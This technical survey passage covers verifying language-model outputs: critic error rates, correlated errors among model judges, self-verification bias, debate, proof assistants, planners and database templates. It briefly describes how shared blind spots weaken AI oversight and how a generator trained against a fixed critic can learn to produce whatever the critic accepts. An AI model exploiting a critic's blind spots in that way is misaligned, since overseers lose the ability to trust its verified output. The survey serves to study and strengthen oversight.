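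Many systems ask the generator to try again when the critic rejects an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to predict the accuracy of such a system after many attempts. The improvement over the generator's own accuracy, which the paper calls "verifier gain", is 27 percentage points in the example at p = 0.6. Across 144 pairs of models, the predicted gain tracked the real one more closely after ten attempts than after three.

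The prediction is exact only if all questions are equally hard for the generator. The system should abstain on questions the generator always gets wrong, but retrying makes it more likely to answer them. With f = 0.2, the critic releases a wrong answer to such a question 20% of the time if the system makes one attempt, and 89% of the time if it makes up to ten and the verdicts are independent.

### Adding more critics

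A system can add a second critic with the same rates and release an answer only if both accept it. If the critics' errors are independent, both accept 81% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. At p = 0.6, the share of released answers that are right then rises from 87% to 97%, and coverage falls from 62% to 50%. If the two critics make identical errors, adding the second changes neither figure.

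Real pairs fall in between, because some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Each critic removes more of the easy errors than the convincing ones, so the next critic faces a harder set. Suppose half of the wrong answers have a 10% chance of passing each critic and the other half have a 50% chance, so f averages 30%. If every wrong answer had a 30% chance of passing each critic, only 0.24% would pass five. With the mixture, 1.6% do, nearly all of them from the convincing half.

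*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates how often released answers are right when critics' errors may be correlated. If the generator is right with probability p, critics never reject right answers, and a wrong answer passes all k critics with average probability m_k, then a released answer is right with probability p/(p + (1 − p)m_k). In the paper's main example, p is 0.5, a critic passes a wrong answer 30% of the time on average, and the correlation between two critics' verdicts on wrong answers is 0.3. With five critics, 95.3% of released answers are right, compared with 99.8% if the critics were independent. With ten, the figures are 98.2% and 99.9994%.

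A blind spot shared by all critics limits accuracy. If half of the generator's answers are right and 5% of the wrong ones pass every critic, accuracy among accepted answers can't exceed 95.2%, however many critics the system has. False rejections also accumulate. Ten independent critics that each accept 90% of right answers will unanimously accept only 35% of them. Han shows that extra critics can even lower accuracy if convincing errors pass them more often than right answers do. These results come from a simplified model tested only on synthetic data, so how much they matter depends on how correlated real critics are.

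### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer, and so were pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

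Suppose a critic answers the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If it also misses half of the questions the generator misses, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers, so f is 30%. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, f would be 17%. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

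A critic that judges one answer at a time has a similar bias. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 models, without a reference answer. All nine judges favoured models that gave answers like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen). They also found that mistakes were becoming more similar as models became more capable.

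Newer models still show this pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for models that judge which of two responses is better. Their main group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation ρ between the judges' errors was 0.206. They estimate the number of independent judges that would carry the same statistical information as

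n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5.

Three frontier judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open one reduced the correlation to 0.07, but the small judges were much less accurate. The lower correlation didn't make up for this. A majority vote of six frontier and five small judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

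In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice legal questions, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Replacing the language model with another type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, at grading against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters or conventions that the criteria left out, so the judges may not be to blame for all of the overlap.

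### Checking one's own answers

A critic is most prone to sharing the generator's errors when it uses the same weights. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Han notes that self-feedback could even lower accuracy. Han also cites a 2025 measurement across 14 open models, in which models missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when they appeared to be someone else's.

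A critic that accepts its own wrong answers may accept other models' wrong answers just as readily, so a fair test of whether it favours its own has to compare the two. *Verification Mirage* (2026) made this comparison on medical image questions. Every model judged wrong answers from every model without being told which had produced them. After adjusting for how readily each critic accepted wrong answers overall and how convincing each generator's errors were, the paper found that all six critics accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'.

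Models trained to reason at length before answering often check their work without being asked. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" in the outputs of 21 models. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, which had this training, used them in 96% and 73% of outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This measure is crude, since a model can write "wait" without finding an error.

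The newer models gained almost nothing from checking their finished answers again. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had already done the useful checking. In the formula, reasoning raises p, and the remaining errors are ones the model has already missed, so a second call to the same model has an s/f close to 1.

In experiments by Lu and colleagues on nine sets of problems, critics from a different model family than the generator brought the largest gains, followed by other models from the same family and then the generator itself. More accurate models accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where a critic can retrace the steps of an answer.

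### Why labelled errors matter

Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that a critic trained only on true text cannot, in general, learn to detect hallucinations, even with unlimited examples. In their setting, the critic is given true statements one after another, along with a generator's output. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the generator ever produces a false statement.

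A small example shows the difficulty. All possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either only the first N are true, for some unknown N, or all of them are. The generator produces every statement, so it hallucinates unless all of them are true. If the detector keeps seeing only statement 1, it must eventually report that the generator hallucinates, because N might be 1. If statement 2 then appears and keeps repeating, the detector may change its verdict, but it must eventually report hallucination again, because N might be 2. If this continues forever with each new statement, every statement is true, but the detector keeps reporting hallucination and never settles on the right answer.

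Adding labelled false statements solves this problem. If N is 2, the detector eventually receives statement 3 labelled as false, which never happens if all statements are true. Karbasi and colleagues prove that with examples of both kinds, detection is possible for every countable collection of possible truths. The detector can go through the list of candidates and keep the first one that fits all the labels so far.

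Both results describe what happens eventually when examples arrive in the least helpful order. They don't give the number of labels a real critic would need or the error rate it would have. They do show that labelled errors can settle cases that no amount of true text can, though true text alone may work well enough on some topics.

The critic's own verdicts are a poor substitute for labels. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) estimated f by asking a critic about the same answers many times and fitting a statistical model to how often it accepted each one. This method cannot distinguish a wrong answer that the critic accepts every time from a right one. The estimate was too low for all eight configurations based on Qwen models, by 16 to 31 percentage points.

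### A verifier for questions about images and documents

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested a critic meant mainly to make a system abstain. They took questions about scientific images and long documents and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by hiding the relevant page or adding a contradictory caption. One model, the reasoner, proposed an answer. A second model call, the verifier, approved it or replaced it with "I don't know". In another version, the verifier could also send the answer back for revision, for up to three rounds.

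The table shows results for the document questions. Coverage and selective risk are calculated from the published rates, and any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. The "strict prompt" was given to a single model and described the consequences of wrong answers.

| System | Answerable questions: right | Unanswerable questions: abstained | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
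| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 67% | 17% | 91% | 60% |
| With strict prompt | 65% | 71% | 63% | 43% |
| With verifier | 46% | 85% | 38% | 34% |
| With verifier, up to three rounds | 46% | 83% | 39% | 36% |
| GPT-5 alone | 63% | 2% | 99% | 65% |
| With strict prompt | 61% | 54% | 72% | 53% |
| With verifier | 56% | 69% | 57% | 47% |
| With verifier, up to three rounds | 60% | 49% | 73% | 55% |

Adding a verifier made both models abstain far more often on unanswerable questions, but it also withheld many right answers. Assuming the reasoner performed as Claude did alone, the Claude verifier accepted about 69% of right answers and 24% of wrong ones. Verifiers overrode the reasoner on 27% to 52% of questions, depending on the experiment.

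The strict prompt achieved much of the same effect at a lower cost. Madhusudhan and colleagues also gave each system a single score covering both its answers and its abstentions. On the document questions, the best single-model prompt beat the best verifier system for all three models tested. On the image questions, the verifier helped GPT-5 clearly and Claude slightly, but made Qwen 2.5 worse. The team chose the best prompts using the test questions, which inflates all these scores.

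Further rounds didn't improve the trade-off between coverage and selective risk. With GPT-5, they raised coverage from 57% to 73% and selective risk from 47% to 55%. We would expect this if each revision gives the reasoner another chance to produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

### Checking proofs written in ordinary language

Proofs are a demanding test for critics because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. Proof assistants, which check each step mechanically, don't yet cover much of the mathematics that researchers work on, so several systems use language models to check proofs written in ordinary prose.

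*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a verifier checks proofs written by a model. In early tests, a model asked to check a proof in the same session in which it wrote the proof tended to accept its own argument, so QED gives the verifier only the problem and the finished proof. The verifier first compares the problem statement word by word with what the proof proves, because provers sometimes made a problem easier by changing a condition. It also looks up every cited theorem. It reads the proof in detail, step by step, only if the proof passes these checks.

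An and colleagues ran QED on 18 research projects proposed by specialists, and it solved five. With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the specialists upheld all 17. The measured selective risk, the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, was therefore zero. An and colleagues call this the false-positive rate, but that term usually refers to f, the share of wrong proofs accepted. If the 17 proofs were independent draws, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true selective risk would be 16%, but proofs from the same project aren't independent. We also can't calculate s, the share of right proofs accepted, without knowing how many of the 197 rejected proofs were right.

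Even so, the result is surprising because the prover and verifier have the same weights, and models readily accept their own errors. Separate contexts and a fixed list of narrow checks may help the verifier catch some errors it would otherwise miss. An and colleagues report that their earliest version, which also used separate calls to one model, accepted flawed proofs more often.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) takes narrow checks further. The critic splits a proof into small steps and must write out each one in more detail, listing the assumptions and outside theorems the step needs. It marks a step as verified only if it can do this, and as flawed only if it can point to a specific error. Other steps stay open, and a proof with open steps doesn't pass, so the critic can withhold approval without claiming that the proof is wrong.

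On 21 research-level proofs, the method rejected all ten invalid ones and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. It did not accept one valid proof because that proof assumed a certain group was linear. Specialists in the area assume this by convention, but the general definition doesn't require it.

A simpler method that read each proof sentence by sentence also judged 18 of the 21 correctly, but it accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones. The strict method is the safer choice for a system that should abstain when in doubt, though a difference of one proof is weak evidence. The strict method rejected all ten invalid proofs, but that result is still consistent with an f of up to 26%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws, but Sun suspects that its training data included discussions of these public problems.

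### When a panel of critics fails without notice

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) recorded everything that happened in a proof-writing system during three runs on one open problem. The problem is to find what share of a conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. Earlier work had placed the answer between 3/5 and 2/3. All three critics, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to approve a proof.

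Twelve proof attempts reached the critics, and none passed. In ten of them, the Claude critic had returned either no readable verdict or a service error. The system recorded each of these failures as a refusal to approve, so unanimous acceptance was impossible whatever the proof contained. Nothing alerted the operators, because the records looked the same as real rejections. Treating a failed check as a refusal is sensible for one critic, but combined with a unanimity rule it produced a system that could only abstain. Xu and colleagues suggest recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and raising an alarm.

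Gemini approved three purported proofs that the answer is 2/3, but GPT rejected them. A system with Gemini as its only critic would have announced a solution three times. No specialist has judged these proofs, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether a second check by Gemini would have caught the same problems. Their results show that critics' errors can differ enough to change whether a system announces a solution, but not that the second critic had to be a different model.

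A third failure affected the system's memory. The system kept a library of short results, called lemmas, for later attempts to use, and drew them from both proofs and critics' reviews. Of 93 stored lemmas, 24 came from reviews of rejected arguments. One of these, that a calculation "gives p = 4/9, not 5/8", was a critic's correction to a faulty proof, but without the review it looked like an established fact about the problem. About 12% of the library's answers to later provers cited at least one lemma taken from a review. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this led to more errors. The other 69 lemmas had no better guarantee of being correct, because they came from proofs that no panel had approved.

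### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person or a weaker model that couldn't check either answer alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps. Each states its value at the halfway point. If the two values match, the disagreement arises in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds one step is left, and the judge needs to check only that step.

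Irving and colleagues prove the more general result that a judge with limited time can use a debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly a very long time. With a single adviser, the same judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers have short proofs. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge decides the last step correctly.

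Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater may build a long argument containing an error that its honest opponent can't find, even though the opponent knows the conclusion is false. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof requires the argument to be stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging its parts don't change the conclusion. Correlated errors remain a problem, because neither debater has a reason to challenge a false belief they share.

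Experiments support debate mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Model judges reached 76% accuracy with a debate and 48% without, and human judges reached 88% and 60%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found a similar benefit on reading tasks. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

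Developers also use the word "debate" for a looser method, in which several models read one another's answers and revise their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that a simple majority vote accounted for most of the gains from this method on seven benchmarks. The three-round system of Madhusudhan and colleagues is of this type, and its extra rounds didn't help. The theorems for debate don't cover these systems, because the models don't have to narrow a disagreement to a step that the judge can check.

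### Training against a critic

A generator trained against a fixed critic may learn to produce whatever the critic accepts, which raises f. To counter this, developers can keep collecting the generator's latest outputs, have people label them, and retrain the critic on the errors it missed. They can also keep one critic out of training and use it only to decide what to release. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's error rates separately for each model it judges, using answers of known quality. Training in effect makes the generator a new model, so the developer would need to repeat the measurement after every round.

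Han recommends making the critic less like the generator by using a different model family, a different source of evidence or an outside tool. Evidence on frontier models suggests that using another company's model may not make the critic different enough. An outside tool leaves the generator less to exploit, because a fixed rule's result doesn't depend on how well a wrong argument is written.

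## Mechanical checkers: proofs, databases and fixed rules

A mechanical checker is a program that tests an answer by fixed rules. If the rules fit the question, the checker accepts no wrong answers, so f in the previous section's formula is zero. Every released answer is then right, even if the generator guesses at random and p, its own chance of being right, is low.

Coverage still depends on the generator. If each independent attempt is right with probability p and the checker accepts every right answer, ten attempts find one with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That is 65% when p is 0.1 but only 1% when p is 0.001. Retrying with a sound mechanical checker takes more time and money but never lets a wrong answer through, whereas a fallible critic might accept one on any retry. If the checker rejects every attempt, the system abstains.

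### Proposing and checking plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turns this division of labour into a general design. A language model proposes a plan, and a set of checkers tests it. "Hard" checkers test correctness, and the plan must pass all of them before the system releases it. "Soft" checkers judge matters such as style and may be language models themselves. If a checker finds a problem, the system reports it to the model and asks for another plan.

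Kambhampati and colleagues report tests on Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks. The hard checker, VAL, works from a formal description of what each action requires and changes, so it rejects a plan that lifts a block with another on top. The system solved 82% of the puzzles within 15 rounds of feedback. It solved 70% of delivery problems, but only about 10% of the block puzzles when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. VAL had approved every released plan in all three cases, so the guarantee was the same even though the share of problems solved differed.

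The guarantee holds only for the formal description. If the description omits that a robot arm can't lift heavy blocks, VAL will approve plans that fail on a real robot.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the design on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds per question. The table shows the share of questions solved.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | With checkers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | With checkers |
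|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8% | 24% | 4% | 25% |
| Trips between cities | 3% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| Meeting friends | 49% | 60% | 57% | 70% |
| Finding a calendar slot | 56% | 83% | 73% | 89% |

If Claude had a 39% chance of solving each city trip and its attempts were independent, it would have solved over 99% of them within ten rounds. It solved 47%, so most of the failures were on trips that Claude kept getting wrong.

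Gundawar and colleagues say that every plan the system releases is guaranteed correct. Their checkers came from the benchmarks' own code, which makes correctness easier to guarantee than it would be in practice. Even so, the task in the meetings benchmark was to meet as many friends as possible, and the checker tested only whether a plan was feasible. A plan to meet one friend could therefore pass when meeting five was possible.

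Kambhampati and colleagues based their proposal partly on the claim that language models can't plan on their own, but newer results count against that claim. Corrêa (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning problems, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. A better generator raises coverage, but Gemini still failed on 115 problems, and it took a validation tool to identify the working plans.

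Other objections concern cost and scope. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired OpenAI's o1 with a checker and stopped one trip-planning test after four rounds had cost $535. *Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) argues that many informal tasks, such as those involving emotions or ethics, have no checker, and that a checker can test only what its formal language can express.

The model can also write a formal description of the problem and let a conventional planner solve it, as *SokoBench* (2026) did for a box-pushing puzzle. The planner both finds the answer and guarantees that it is correct, but only for the problem the model wrote down.

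### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which users write theorems and proofs that a computer can check. It treats a proof of "if A, then B" as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose we have a proof that if n is even, then n² is even. Given a proof that 6 is even, this function returns a proof that 6² is even. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, makes sure the function received the kind of proof it requires, so it would reject a proof that 6 is positive.

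Long proofs consist of many such steps, and the kernel checks them all in the same way, whether a person or a language model wrote them. Lean leaves two loopholes, because it lets users mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. A system that relies on Lean therefore has to confirm that the finished proof contains no "sorry" and uses only the standard axioms.

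*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of checking with informal proof-writing. Its first system, Rethlas, writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and another model call reviews it. A second system, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean. It first writes an outline with the placeholder "sorry" at each gap, then fills the gaps one by one, using Lean's error messages and splitting hard gaps into smaller ones.

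The two systems, Rethlas and Archon, were tested on a question that the mathematician D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, about whether one property of certain algebraic structures implies a stronger one. Rethlas constructed a counterexample in about 45 minutes. Archon then formalised the result in some 19,000 lines of Lean, which took about 80 hours. The only human help during the formalisation was downloading paywalled papers.

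Readers can trust the result without reading all 19,000 lines. People reviewed a short specification of the theorem, and a separate tool confirmed that the formal theorem matched it and that the proof used only standard axioms. For two other research problems that Archon formalised, people reviewed the main statements and definitions in about five minutes per problem.

### A valid proof of a different statement

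The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't tell whether that statement matches the user's question. Suppose a user asks whether an account can ever be overdrawn if the bank allows every withdrawal. A model translates the question into Lean using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) for all amounts. It then states that for any deposits d and withdrawals w,

d − w ≥ 0.

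Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 30 − 50 is 0. This makes the statement true, and the kernel accepts a one-line proof. The assistant tells the user that the account can never be overdrawn, although depositing 30 and withdrawing 50 would leave a balance of −20. If the model had used integers, which include negative numbers, the statement would have been false and the kernel would have rejected any attempted proof.

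Such errors are common in harder material. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent translates and reviews the theorem statement and others construct the proof. They tested the translation step on 143 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers. Lean accepted 97% or 99% of the translated statements, depending on the underlying model, but only 57% or 62% were also faithful to the original. A learned critic, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged faithfulness, so the faithfulness figures are uncertain too.

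If the system could prove every statement that Lean accepted, about four in ten of its machine-checked theorems would state something different from the original question. The real share could be lower, because some mistranslated statements are false and can't be proved, or higher, if mistranslation tends to make statements easier to prove.

One of the paper's showcase results has a gap of this kind. The original result concerns number systems of positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself a certain prime number of times gives 0. Arithmetic on a five-hour clock is an example, since 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Turing Agent instead proved a theorem about systems of characteristic zero, such as ordinary fractions, where this never happens. The difference matters because 5x is always zero on the five-hour clock but not among fractions. Chen and colleagues disclose the change, but they still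 count the case among three previously unresolved verification tasks their system completed.

### When only part of the output has a proof

That result comes from a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI grouped them into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. For those, a reader mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, rather than check the whole argument as the other results require.

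OpenAI acknowledges that some of the unformalised results could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. Lean's kernel would reject a formal proof broken by a sign error. Some of the revisions clarified the conditions of a result, and the kernel can't check whether those are the conditions the writer intended.

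Sometimes the formal proof covers only part of a single result. One manuscript claims that, for random logical formulas with n variables, the number of conditions needed to make a formula impossible to satisfy has a variance that grows no faster than n. OpenAI's Lean files proved only a weaker limit, n log n. A reader who saw that Lean files came with the manuscript could easily have assumed that they covered its main claim. Turing Agent later proved the stronger limit in Lean, using 108 auxiliary results.

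OpenAI had taken a stricter approach in August, when it released only ten results. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten had complete Lean proofs with no "sorry". An assistant that releases results with and without such proofs should label each claim separately, because a proof of one claim does not verify the others.

### When the search finds no proof

Most of the 4,000 problems apparently led to no published manuscript, but that doesn't make the conjectures behind them false. The model may have been too weak or run out of time, or the formal library may have lacked the necessary definitions. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms.

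To answer "no", a system needs a proof that the statement is false, such as a counterexample. This is why Ju and colleagues told Rethlas to explore both possibilities in Anderson's question. If the system finds neither a proof nor a disproof, it should abstain.

The same problem affects automatic tests of translation, such as one that tries to prove a new formal statement equivalent to a trusted one. Chen and colleagues decided not to rely on this test because the proof search can run out of time even when the translation is right.

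Failing to find an answer justifies a "no" when the search is exhaustive. If a program has checked every slot in a calendar and found none free, no meeting is possible. If a language model has proposed ten slots and none worked, a slot it didn't propose may still be free.

### Databases and structural abstention

Company databases hold exact figures that most staff can't look up because they don't know how to write queries. A language model can write the query, but if it picks the wrong column, the query often returns a plausible number that the user has no way to check. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) describes a system developed at Apple that avoids this by letting the model help choose the question but not the value returned.

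The language model talks to the user and collects details such as the product, city and date. A fixed program then looks for a match among a few thousand question templates. For each template, someone who knows the database has specified which table to use and how to combine its figures. The system restates the matched question in plain words and asks the user to confirm it. Ordinary code then builds the query, and the database computes the answer. If no template fits, the system declines and suggests the closest questions it can answer.

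Wu calls this structural abstention. It requires no confidence score or threshold, because a question without a template never becomes a query.

Suppose a user asks for phone sales in "premium" and "standard" stores, and some stores have both labels. Premium stores sold 500 phones and standard stores sold 800, but both figures include the 200 phones sold in stores with both labels. Adding them gives 1,300 and counts those 200 phones twice. A model writing its own query might return that total without mentioning the overlap. Wu's system has no template for the combination, so it asks the user to choose one type of store at a time.

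The guarantee depends on the templates. If a template queries the wrong table, every answer that uses it will be wrong, and no later step will detect the error. Users may also confirm a question without reading it carefully. A language model that words the reply could miscopy the figure, so ordinary code should insert it.

The system ran for about two years, but Wu publishes no accuracy or coverage figures. The team also didn't record how often the system answered directly, asked for more details or declined. Wu acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the central claim, that users notice this system's failures more often than those of a model that writes its own queries.

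We therefore don't know how much coverage the design lost by requiring a handwritten template for every new type of question. Wu thinks the design suits staff who ask the same kinds of questions repeatedly and can't check the query. An analyst who investigates new questions and can read queries is better off with a model that writes them.

Toward the end of the project, the team began moving to an agent that looks up names and dates with tools and then writes the query itself. Wu sees this as support for the original design, because the database still did the arithmetic and the tool calls left a partial record. But the model's query affects which number comes back, and Wu's own comparison lists "fluent wrong answer" as how the agent fails. The team gave up the guarantee for broader coverage.

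### Rules for ordinary text

Simple rules can check parts of an ordinary written answer. The easiest is exact quotation matching, in which a program searches the cited document for the quoted words and rejects the quotation if they aren't there. This stops invented quotations, but not misleading ones. If a document says "It is a myth that the bridge opened in 1912", the quotation "the bridge opened in 1912" passes. The rule can also reject a genuine quotation because of a punctuation difference or scanning error, which lowers coverage without adding errors.

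A program can also look up each citation and check that the work exists, with the right title and authors, but this doesn't show that the work supports the claim. In another test by Ju and colleagues, Rethlas needed a theorem from a book it couldn't access, so it cited a survey instead. The survey was real and its proof referred to the right theorem, but the statement Rethlas cited didn't contain the required claim. Rethlas's own reviewing model passed the citation, and a citation lookup would have passed it too.

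Amazon sells a more ambitious check, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that build assistants on its Bedrock service. A language model translates a document, such as a refund policy, into logical rules that the customer can review and correct. When the assistant answers a question, the service translates the exchange into the same logical language, and a solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy". The error rate for a particular policy or stream of questions depends on both translations, and this best-case figure doesn't bound it.

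Even with perfect translation, a false premise can lead the solver to a false conclusion. Suppose the solver's rules allow returns within 30 days, and a customer bought a coat 20 days ago. It follows that the customer may return it. But if the company shortened the period to 14 days last week and nobody updated the rules, the conclusion is false even though the reasoning is valid. Contradictory premises are worse, because in standard logic any conclusion follows from them. Someone has to keep the premises true and consistent, and the solver can help only with consistency.

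### How far mechanical checking reaches

Mechanical checking works best when an organisation controls the facts or the rules. An assistant can check a refund against the current policy, a total against the accounts, or a meeting time against several calendars. It can't mechanically check career advice or a judgement about why a war began, because nobody has formally stated what would make the answer right.

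Many factual questions can be only partly checked mechanically. As with the Soviet stamps, a program can match a figure to its source but can't show that the source is right. Even proposed systems that wrap a whole assistant in symbolic machinery would need a source for their facts.

Coverage is limited in mathematics too. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains over 267,000 theorems. Ju and colleagues still ruled out five of the ten research problems they considered for Archon because the library lacked the necessary foundations.

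There is reason for optimism because automatic formalisation is quickly becoming cheaper. Ju and colleagues estimate that an experienced person writes 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day, so Archon's 19,000 lines would take that person roughly four to six months. Archon's code is wordy, which inflates the comparison, but 80 hours is still far less time. The two smaller projects cost about $1,200 and $750 in model use. As costs fall, developers can afford to formalise results that would never have justified months of expert time.

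Developers can also test translations before trusting them. Chen and colleagues describe a system, Theo, that checks new definitions by proving simple facts that should follow from them. In the bank example, requiring the formal balance to be −20 after a deposit of 30 and a withdrawal of 50 would have exposed the mistake. A system could also translate a question twice and abstain unless Lean can prove the two versions equivalent, although models may misread the question the same way both times.

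Tax rules, benefit rules and insurance contracts seem the most promising areas outside mathematics and software. They already state conditions and consequences, and many people ask questions about the same text, so one careful formalisation could serve all of those people. Someone would still have to decide what vague terms such as "reasonable effort" mean and revise the formal version whenever the rules changed.

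## Combining components: how an error budget is divided

Most assistants mix parts that a program can check exactly with parts whose error rates a developer can only estimate. To promise anything about the released answer, the developer has to combine the exact checks and the estimates into one bound on its error.

### The union bound

The chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of each component's chance of failing. Suppose a retriever misses the passage that settles the question 5% of the time, and a generator answers wrongly 5% of the time when it receives that passage. If neither fails, the answer is right, so at most 10% of answers are wrong.

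This rule, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. If both parts fail on the same questions, the total failure rate is 5%. If their failures are independent, it is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If they never fail on the same question, it is the full 10%.

The bound can also be used to divide an error budget, the total error probability allowed, among the system's parts. If an answer has 20 claims and a budget of 10%, equal shares allow each claim a 0.5% chance of being wrong. If the errors were known to be independent, each share would rise only to 0.525%. But if each claim had a 5% chance of being wrong, the bound on the chance of any error would be a useless 100%, while the chance under independence would be 64%.

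The bound is loosest when failures coincide, as they would if all 20 claims came from one unreliable web page. One false claim is enough to make an answer wrong, so errors make fewer answers wrong when they occur together than when they are spread out. Correlated errors were harmful in a panel of critics because a wrong answer gets through only if every critic misses it.

Small shares also take many graded claims to verify. To show with 95% confidence that claims of some type are wrong at most 0.5% of the time, a developer would need about 600 independent graded claims with no errors. Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter avoids this problem by calibrating on whole answers, so the error budget doesn't have to be divided among the claims.

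### TRAQ: a budget for the retriever and one for the generator

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) divides an error budget between retrieval and generation. The system returns a set of answers and bounds the chance that none of them is correct. It works in three steps.

1. The retriever fetches 20 passages and scores each by the inner product of its embedding with the question's. A conformal threshold keeps the best ones. The calibration questions come with a marked "most relevant" passage, so the set contains that passage with probability at least 1 − α_R.
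2. For each passage kept, the generator writes 30 answers. The system groups answers with the same meaning and uses each group's share of the 30 as its confidence. A second conformal threshold, calibrated with the marked passage in the prompt, decides which groups to keep. When the generator has the marked passage, the kept groups include a right answer with probability at least 1 − α_G.
3. The system combines the answers kept for all the passages and removes duplicates.

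The final set can lack a right answer only if the retriever dropped the marked passage or the generator's set for that passage lacked a right answer. The other passages can only add answers. By the union bound, set coverage is at least 1 − (α_R + α_G).

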